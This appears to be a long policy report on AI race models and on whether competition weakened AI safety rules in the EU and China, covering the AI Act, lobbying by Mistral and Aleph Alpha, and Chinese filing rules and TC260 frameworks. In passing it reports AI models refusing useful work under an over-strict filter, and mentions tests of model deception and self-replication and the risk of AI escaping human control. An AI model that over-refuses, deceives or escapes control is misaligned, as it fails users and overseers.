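Extra teams usually raise the risk because they make a close finish more likely. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. More teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

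*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that when there are more competitors, they shift resources from safety to speed. But under some conditions, a government can make the race safer by entering it with a cautious project of its own. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, such a project can encourage private competitors to be more careful too. This would be a good argument for a national model, but the French, German and Chinese authorities did not make it in 2023, when they wanted to catch up.

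The finding that more information raises the risk is less robust. It holds in the table because teams that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to take risks, but the order can reverse even in the original model. With two teams, and μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

Luck matters as well. For Emery-Xu and colleagues, the chance that the first state wins is

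P = exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If two evenly matched states take the same precautions and one then cuts its precautions by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent when m is 1, to 73 percent when m is 10, and to 99 percent when m is 50. The incentive to accept the extra danger is therefore weak when m is 1 and very strong when m is 50. In the paper's main example, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

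Their example is the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because it shows how many missiles the Americans built, not how carefully they built them.

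### What changes when the loser counts too

In the original model of the race, a team that loses never deploys anything, but a company whose language model is eight months behind still sells it to customers. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, both states chose less safety, because each is slowed by its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. At maximum enmity, if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and neither knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner contributes to it. A distant follower could therefore still do damage, even though it gives the leader no reason to hurry.

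A state that is behind may also deploy a risky technology early. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can either deploy it at once or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it may deploy early because waiting would probably mean losing. In that case the danger falls when the follower catches up, which is the reverse of the original result. A state that tries to slow a capable rival might therefore create the most danger by keeping it just behind.

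*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a race can lower safety standards. Pairs of people played a game in which a safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised that player's chance of a setback, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind, and after their opponent had just chosen it. However, the study's preregistered predictions failed. The groups with limits of 60 and 90 percent did not differ significantly, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind came from later analysis of the same data, so they need to be replicated. The players were also risking their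 own winnings, whereas a government or company could put everyone at risk.

### Sharing safety knowledge

If a researcher gives every developer a cheap way to make models safer, the risk falls as long as they keep building the same models. But developers may use the improvement to release a more powerful model that they would previously have thought too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation, and drivers do the same if they go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

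Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version of a related model by Trager and others, explains how competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety improvement. It describes an increase in total risk as very unlikely in practice, because that would require quite restrictive assumptions. Large improvements help more reliably than small ones. Improvements also help when developers are already building the most powerful system they can, because taking more risk would gain them no extra performance. This probably describes leading companies better than cautious ones, so sharing safety methods with leading companies is still worthwhile.

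*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that the leader in a technology race share other technology with the follower in exchange for restraint. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Cash works less well because the leader can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The United States has mostly done the opposite with China by restricting its access to chips.

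### When rivals hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and slow down or speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

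Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, but safety research advances only half as fast as they do. If both slow down to match the research, their profits grow by 5 percent a year instead. Both are therefore better off holding back if racing brings a yearly disaster risk above 5 percent, yet each might still gain by speeding up alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that low risk leads to racing, high risk leads to restraint, and intermediate risk can lead to either. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is a good reason to doubt the older advice that it is safest for rivals not to know about each other's progress.

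In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. If both states fear losing control of the technology enough, they pause. If they are nearly level and fear losing the race more, they race. Between these extremes, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but a reader can accept the paper's logic without accepting the 15 percent figure.

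*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not be in a state's own interest, because it makes the state's opponent more likely to race. RAND, an American research organisation, is less hopeful because its model suggests that incentives will favour faster development until states have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

### Three objections

One objection to this theory is that states are not single actors. Mistral's managers, not the French government, decide how long to test a model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its race between two states leaves out private companies and smaller countries. The usual reply is that governments can take control when they care enough, as the American order against Anthropic showed. That reply works for access to models and chips but less well for safety, because competition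 already gives companies a reason to hurry without a government order. The theory is therefore more convincing if the teams are companies and rivalry between states is one of several pressures on them.

The second objection is that safety need not cost speed. People won't buy a self-driving car that crashes, and a company won't use a chatbot that insults its customers. Jensen and colleagues include this in their model with

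safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and α describe how well spending on safety works, and θ is the "safety tax". Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and performance doubles while spending on safety stays the same. If θ is 1, the odds halve and the chance falls to 82 percent. If θ is −0.5, because better models are easier to make safe, the chance rises to 93 percent.

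For ordinary reliability, θ may well be close to zero or negative. That seems less likely for precautions against rare disasters, because customers cannot see them and they delay a release or block useful work. Anthropic's filter for Fable blocked useful work, and the cybersecurity test that Mistral advertised for Large 4 penalised American models for declining tasks.

*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that ignored safety. This gives developers a strong selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when the harm falls on everyone.

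The last objection is that followers can copy. If a rival can reproduce a breakthrough within months, coming first is worth less and nobody needs to take great risks for it. But copying also shortens the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes a fixed share of the gap each month. At 10 percent a month, a leader that paused would lose half its advantage in about seven months from copying alone. The two effects can cancel out. If copying halves both the lead, from 0.3 to 0.15, and the enmity, from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.3. Copying may even slow some companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experience first.

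### Competing regulators

Developers have so far chosen how much safety to apply, but governments can also lower standards themselves by writing weaker rules, delaying strict ones or exempting a favoured company. They may do this to attract investment or to protect a national champion from costs that its foreign competitors don't have.

Suppose two countries compete for AI investment worth 10. They share it equally if their rules are the same, and the country with looser rules gets all of it if they differ. Loose rules do harm worth 3 to the country that adopts them. If both are strict, each gets 5. A country that loosens alone gets 10 − 3 = 7 and leaves the other with nothing, so both loosen and each ends up with 2. This can happen even if neither country is trying to reach a goal first and their capabilities are far apart. A government whose companies are far behind may be the keenest to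 loosen its rules, because its companies are the most vulnerable.

Jensen and colleagues briefly note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Their use of this argument is not evidence that the rules they oppose would drive companies away. A rule that applies to every model sold in a country gives a developer little reason to move, since it would still have to obey the rule to sell there from abroad. Such a rule can still burden a small domestic company more than a large foreign one.

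Evidence of a race between developers would be shortened tests or early releases in response to a particular rival. Evidence of competition between regulators would be weaker laws that officials or lobbyists justify by pointing to other countries. A weaker law does not prove that any developer has cut its precautions.

One kind of competition can lead to the other, though. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 again, if only the leader's government requires a safety level of at least 0.8, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5. The risk of disaster falls from 70 to 50 percent, but the leader's country loses the race, so its government has a reason to drop the rule. If both governments require 0.8, the follower can no longer win by lowering its safety level, and the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

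## Did the competition weaken AI safety rules in Europe?

In 2023 France and Germany tried to keep most binding safety rules for language models out of the EU's AI Act, partly because they feared the rules would hurt their own developers. They partly succeeded. The final Act dropped most of the duties the European Parliament had proposed for ordinary models, but it imposes binding safety duties on the most powerful ones and sets higher fines than the Parliament wanted. The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act, but not these rules.

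### The Parliament's text of June 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. A company that sold software for screening job applicants would have strict duties, but a developer would have none just for making a general model. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the European Parliament wanted rules for the models too. Parliament approved its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote took place on 14 June 2023, the day Macron promised €500 million at VivaTech.

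Article 28b in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) covered every foundation model, then the usual term for a general-purpose model. Before releasing one, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The developer would also have to test the model extensively during development, for example with independent experts, and check the training data for bias. Other duties included registering the model in an EU database, running a quality management system and keeping the technical documents for ten years. Developers of generative AI would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material.

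The text set no minimum model size and expressly included free and open-source models, so a university that released a small model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

### The French, German and Italian paper

By the autumn, negotiators had agreed on a compromise with stricter rules only for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. In November, Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, rejected it in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how AI is used rather than in the technology, and they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

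They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part was a model card, a document covering such things as the model's number of parameters, intended uses, known limits, and results in tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Governments could introduce sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, and only after an impact assessment. Developers would therefore have had to describe their security tests, but could largely have decided for themselves which tests to run and whether the results were good enough.

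The three governments openly linked the proposal to competition, saying they wanted European companies to emerge and carry European values "in the global race of AI". DailyAI reports that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that a place in the "top AI league" depended on regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

France, Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules for the largest models alone, even though these would have applied mainly to American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big ones. They may also have hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha would soon build models large enough to fall under the stricter rules.

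Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the three countries' paper a U-turn that made a compromise less likely. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to object.

### What the final Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The last column of the table describes the Act as amended in July 2026.

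| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documents, instructions, entry in an EU database | A model card | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| Testing and reducing risks | Every foundation model | Left to codes of conduct | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Threshold | None | None, and opposed to two tiers | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
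| Open-source models | Same duties as others | Not mentioned | No technical documents required, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Both laws with fines set two amounts, and the higher one applies. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties for all general-purpose models. Developers must prepare technical documents that regulators can ask to see, and must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build on it. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

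The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough, and change the threshold as technology improves.

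The threshold spared Europe's champions at first. Mistral's best open model in December 2023, Mixtral, used about 13 billion parameters at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have reached the threshold only after training on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 13 billion) ≈ 128 trillion tokens

This is nearly five times as much text as the German team used for Soofi S in 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought that only GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time, though Epoch AI also puts Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

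Mistral's Large 4 is probably above it. If each of its 3,800 training chips did 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a little over twice the figure for an H100, they would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

or about five weeks. Soofi S, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, is far below it. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide to which language models count as general-purpose at all, so Soofi S has the lighter duties.

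The final Act is therefore much weaker than the Parliament's text for small and medium-sized models. For the largest models, it is at least as strong, and *Article 101* lets the European Commission impose higher fines. The three governments did not get their main demands, because the Act has two tiers and binding rules with penalties. The paper's effect is also smaller if one compares the final Act with the tiered compromise negotiators had already reached, rather than with the Parliament's text. The paper may have made the rules for the lower tier lighter, but it did not stop the EU from regulating models.

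### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha did

Mistral had only 22 employees, but Corporate Europe Observatory found that it had unusually good access to officials. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior official for digital policy, little more than two months after the company's founding. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that, for the first time in his life, the head of state had announced something based on what he had said the week before.

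Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who also held shares in the company. In 2022, while still in office, he wanted more regulation of AI even if that made European law differ from American law. A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He may have sincerely changed his mind about what Europe needed because of ChatGPT, but he also had a financial interest in lighter rules.

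In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained documents in which the company asked the government to regulate applications but not the models themselves. In October the economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI, and the joint paper followed a few weeks later.

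The similarity between Aleph Alpha's papers and the governments' position is good evidence that ministers listened to the company, but weaker evidence that it gave them the idea, because the Commission's original proposal already focused on regulating uses of AI. Mistral denied lobbying to block rules for foundation models, according to techcom.pages.dev's *France’s Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act*. But it was publicly asking for rules on applications instead of model makers, so whether the denial is accurate may depend on what counts as blocking.

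Both companies were content with the final Act. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised the late improvements. Their satisfaction is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with the simpler explanation that neither had a model above the threshold.

### What else explains the outcome?

American companies also wanted lighter rules and had much larger lobbying operations. In 2023, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with business interests. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day. Microsoft (2023) asked negotiators to exempt models that were not commercially deployed from several duties proposed by the Parliament, including testing, quality management and registration. It argued that applying the same rules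 to every model would create "insurmountable barriers" for open-source developers. The final Act also exempts open-source models from some duties, although the exemption is narrower for the most powerful models.

MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating its partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, people involved in the talks noticed that American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for them. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not prove that it was. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and a minister was more likely to listen to a French start-up than to Microsoft.

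Many besides the companies that made models worried about competitiveness. German industry's position paper *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (September 2023) called for measured rules with little paperwork so that Europe could compete with other regions. Italy signed the joint paper with France and Germany although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so protecting a national champion cannot have been the only motive.

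The best defence of the three governments is that the Parliament had written a bad rule. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but when others will adapt the model for thousands of purposes, the developer can hardly foresee every effect on democracy or the rule of law. The law firm Fieldfisher described the resulting documentation duties as extremely extensive in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. OpenAI could afford a department for such work, but a university group probably could not. The Parliament's text might therefore have strengthened the American companies that its supporters wanted to restrain.

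This is a good argument for a threshold and for some relief for open-source developers, but it does not support the joint paper, which rejected the threshold and would have left even GPT-4 under a code that initially carried no penalties. There is also little sign that France and Germany competed to offer companies looser rules, as the theory of regulatory competition predicts. They worked together on a law that applies throughout the EU and to American models sold there. Competition influenced the law mainly through fear of falling further behind the United States, and nobody can say how much of the final text it explains.

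### The Paris summit and the Code of Practice

The international AI safety summits also changed focus. Governments had discussed catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The agenda emphasised investment, practical uses, jobs and the environment. Macron promoted €109 billion of mostly private investment, complained that Europe was too slow for investors, and urged the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

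France, Germany, China and 55 other countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government thought the declaration offered too little on global governance and national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. The summit did not change any law, and the declaration imposed no duties on developers. But France had set the agenda, so the summit is good evidence of how far French priorities had moved towards investment.

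On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of models with systemic risk. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of legal duties. Signing this one is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way.

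About 26 companies signed the EU code of practice at first, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused because it thought the code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's current list, although European companies use many Chinese open models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies a reason to sign even if they dislike the code.

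Opinions differ on whether lobbying weakened the rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies, mostly American, had tried to weaken the rules and had structural advantages from early in the process. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently from people who helped draft the safety chapter, acknowledged difficult trade-offs but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Lobbying could have weakened the rules and still left them the best available, because few other governments had detailed rules of this kind in 2025.

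European companies, including Lufthansa, also sent the EU an open letter in 2025 asking for a two-year pause on its rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Sifted reports that they described the rules as a threat to European champions. The EU let the rules for general-purpose models take effect on 2 August 2025 but delayed those for high-risk uses.

### The omnibus of 2026

The Commission proposed that delay in autumn 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. The Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

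| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on certain sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

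The delay of up to 16 months weakens protection for people such as job applicants assessed by AI systems. The official reason was that companies were supposed to follow technical standards that did not yet exist, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Competition may have made politicians more willing to grant the delay, though enforcing the law without those standards would have caused problems anyway.

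The omnibus also made some rules stricter. It added the two bans after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Developers of language models kept all their duties, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began.

The German government wants to go further. At its digital summit, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for fewer obligations and more room to test ideas, and Chancellor Merz said he wanted European frontier models, according to taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung*. They presented lighter rules and faster development as parts of the same policy. But the summit speeches did not weaken any duty on developers. The standards Germany was about to lower concerned the energy efficiency of data centres,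 which matters for the climate but has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

### How carefully do European developers test?

Companies can test less even if the law stays the same, so their practice needs separate evidence. Mistral was one of 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Such a framework sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous, such as helping with biological weapons, how the company tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them.

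*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that have published such policies. They include Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Cohere, but not Mistral. If Aleph Alpha merges with Cohere, its German customers will have a supplier with a published safety policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the quality of 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them among its staff. The method assesses companies' written commitments but does not check whether they keep them.

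In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment. Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Mistral came last. It received a failing grade, as did xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and its index rewards companies for publishing information. Mistral could be doing tests that it does not publish. The Code of Practice requires Mistral to give the AI Office a safety framework for any model with systemic risk, but not to publish all of it. Mistral's models have also been weaker than the best American ones, so they may have needed less testing for extreme dangers.

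That excuse is less convincing for Large 4, which Mistral advertised for its skill at cybersecurity. The same skill can help attackers, so an open-weight model with it needs careful testing before release, and outsiders need to see enough of the results to judge them.

Mistral does publish some safety tools, including Shieldstral, an open-weight model released in August 2026 that checks text and images against rules a developer writes in ordinary language. It gives a yes or no for each rule, along with a safety score, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). This helps a company keep unwanted content out of its chatbot, but it does not show whether the chatbot's underlying model could help someone plan an attack. Anyone who runs that model privately can also leave the filter out.

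None of this proves that competition made Mistral less careful, because no public evidence shows that the company shortened or skipped a test when a rival was about to release a model. A small staff, a commitment to open weights or a belief that extreme risks are remote could each explain the low grade. xAI and DeepSeek, which are based in countries with very different laws, received failing grades, so it is hard to blame European politics in particular.

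The Commission can now find out more than outside reviewers can, because it can demand Mistral's documents and access to its models for its own tests. If Mistral refused, it could be fined up to €30 million, assuming its annual revenue had reached the €1 billion it expects.

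## Did the competition weaken AI safety rules in China?

Between April and July 2023, China's government softened several duties on developers in the draft of its first rules for language models, probably in part because it wanted to catch up with American companies. It kept its political controls on content, which go much further than anything in Europe or the United States. Competition could not have done much to weaken protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the draft contained hardly any. Officials and researchers have worked on preventing those harms since 2024, but mostly through voluntary guidance.

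### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* on 11 April 2023 (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July. The rules took effect on 15 August.

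| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Fixing faults | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, correct the model and report illegal content; no deadline |
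| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China cannot use the system |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine specified |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Must uphold them |
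| Responsibility for output | The company, as its producer | Unchanged |

Under the draft, a company would have broken the rules whenever its chatbot invented a fact. Every language model does this sometimes, so no company could have complied. The final rules instead require companies to try to prevent this, and officials can judge whether they tried hard enough.

The exemption for research probably helped developers more, because it lets a company train a model and test it internally without asking for permission. However, the draft's Chinese wording is ambiguous. It can also be read as covering only work on services for the public, in which case the final version made an existing limit explicit.

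Dropping the fine made little difference. The maximum was about $14,000, a trivial amount for Baidu, and officials can still suspend a service or impose penalties under other laws.

The government also made some clauses stricter. Companies no longer have a three-month deadline, but they must now report illegal content to the authorities. A new article lets the CAC ask other agencies to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

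### Why the government softened the draft

No official explanation gives foreign competition as the reason for the changes, so the evidence is circumstantial. The final rules give equal weight to development and security, provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and encourage work on chips, algorithms and shared training data. The agencies that signed them include the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, all of which have a stake in growth. In late April, between the draft and final versions, the Politburo called for attention to general AI.

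Lawyers noticed the change at once. TAGAlliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services Shaping the Landscape* (2023) describes the final rules as softer and friendlier to business and innovation. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023) reports that companies and legal experts discussed the draft publicly while the CAC was taking comments. Officials had therefore probably heard that some clauses were impossible to follow.

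The Chinese government would have had to rewrite the accuracy clauses even if it had no foreign rivals. Its promises to support developers are harder to explain unless it wanted to catch up.

### How a company gets approval

A company whose service could influence public opinion must apply through its local cyberspace office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. In practice, this includes any general chatbot offered to the public. The company must describe its model and training data, and submit its own security assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

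The assessment follows requirements that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. They list 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a developer cannot pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

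The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computers or help someone make a weapon. TC260 told companies to pay attention to both dangers but set no test for them.

The local office checks the application and tests the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. Officials call this "filing", but it works like a licence because the company cannot open the service to the public without it. A company that only builds on an approved model can simply register its application locally.

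Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The first approvals came at the end of August. Baidu opened Ernie to the public on 31 August, more than five months after presenting it, and Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime opened their chatbots the same day.

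By the end of 2025 the CAC had approved 748 services, 446 of them that year, and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 services in January and February 2026 and another 72 in March and April, bringing its total to 868. This total counts services, so it includes many small or specialised products.

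Beijing's city government subsidises developers and also helps them through the approval process. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing gave companies individual guidance and had 216 approved models by February 2026, more than any other city. Chinese cities thus seem to compete over the speed of approval, although faster approval is not necessarily less careful.

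### Guidance on severe harm

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials apply it to both politically unwelcome text and dangerous technology. A chatbot that meets the political standard by refusing to discuss Tiananmen may still help a user write malware. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreign governments not to overlook this double meaning when they look for common ground.

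The main official document on severe harm is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version already included the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 revision put more emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on the abuse of open-source models. The revision also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

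Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed to the revision, but companies are not legally required to follow it. Sheehan and Singer think it may preview later standards and possibly regulations.

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models may improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. A new appendix covers agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The framework also lists foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks because they can cut off supplies, as the Korean news site OhmyNews points out, so the official definition of safety now includes the competition with the United States.

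A large Chinese state-affiliated think tank gave the risk of losing control of AI medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

### Laboratories and company promises

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, wrote a more technical framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. The laboratory tested recent models against them in seven areas, including hacking, biology and chemistry, deception and self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

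These results soon became outdated. The laboratory's February 2026 update used harder hacking scenarios and tested ways to reduce the risks, but it covered only five areas and left out biology and chemistry. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk scores on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

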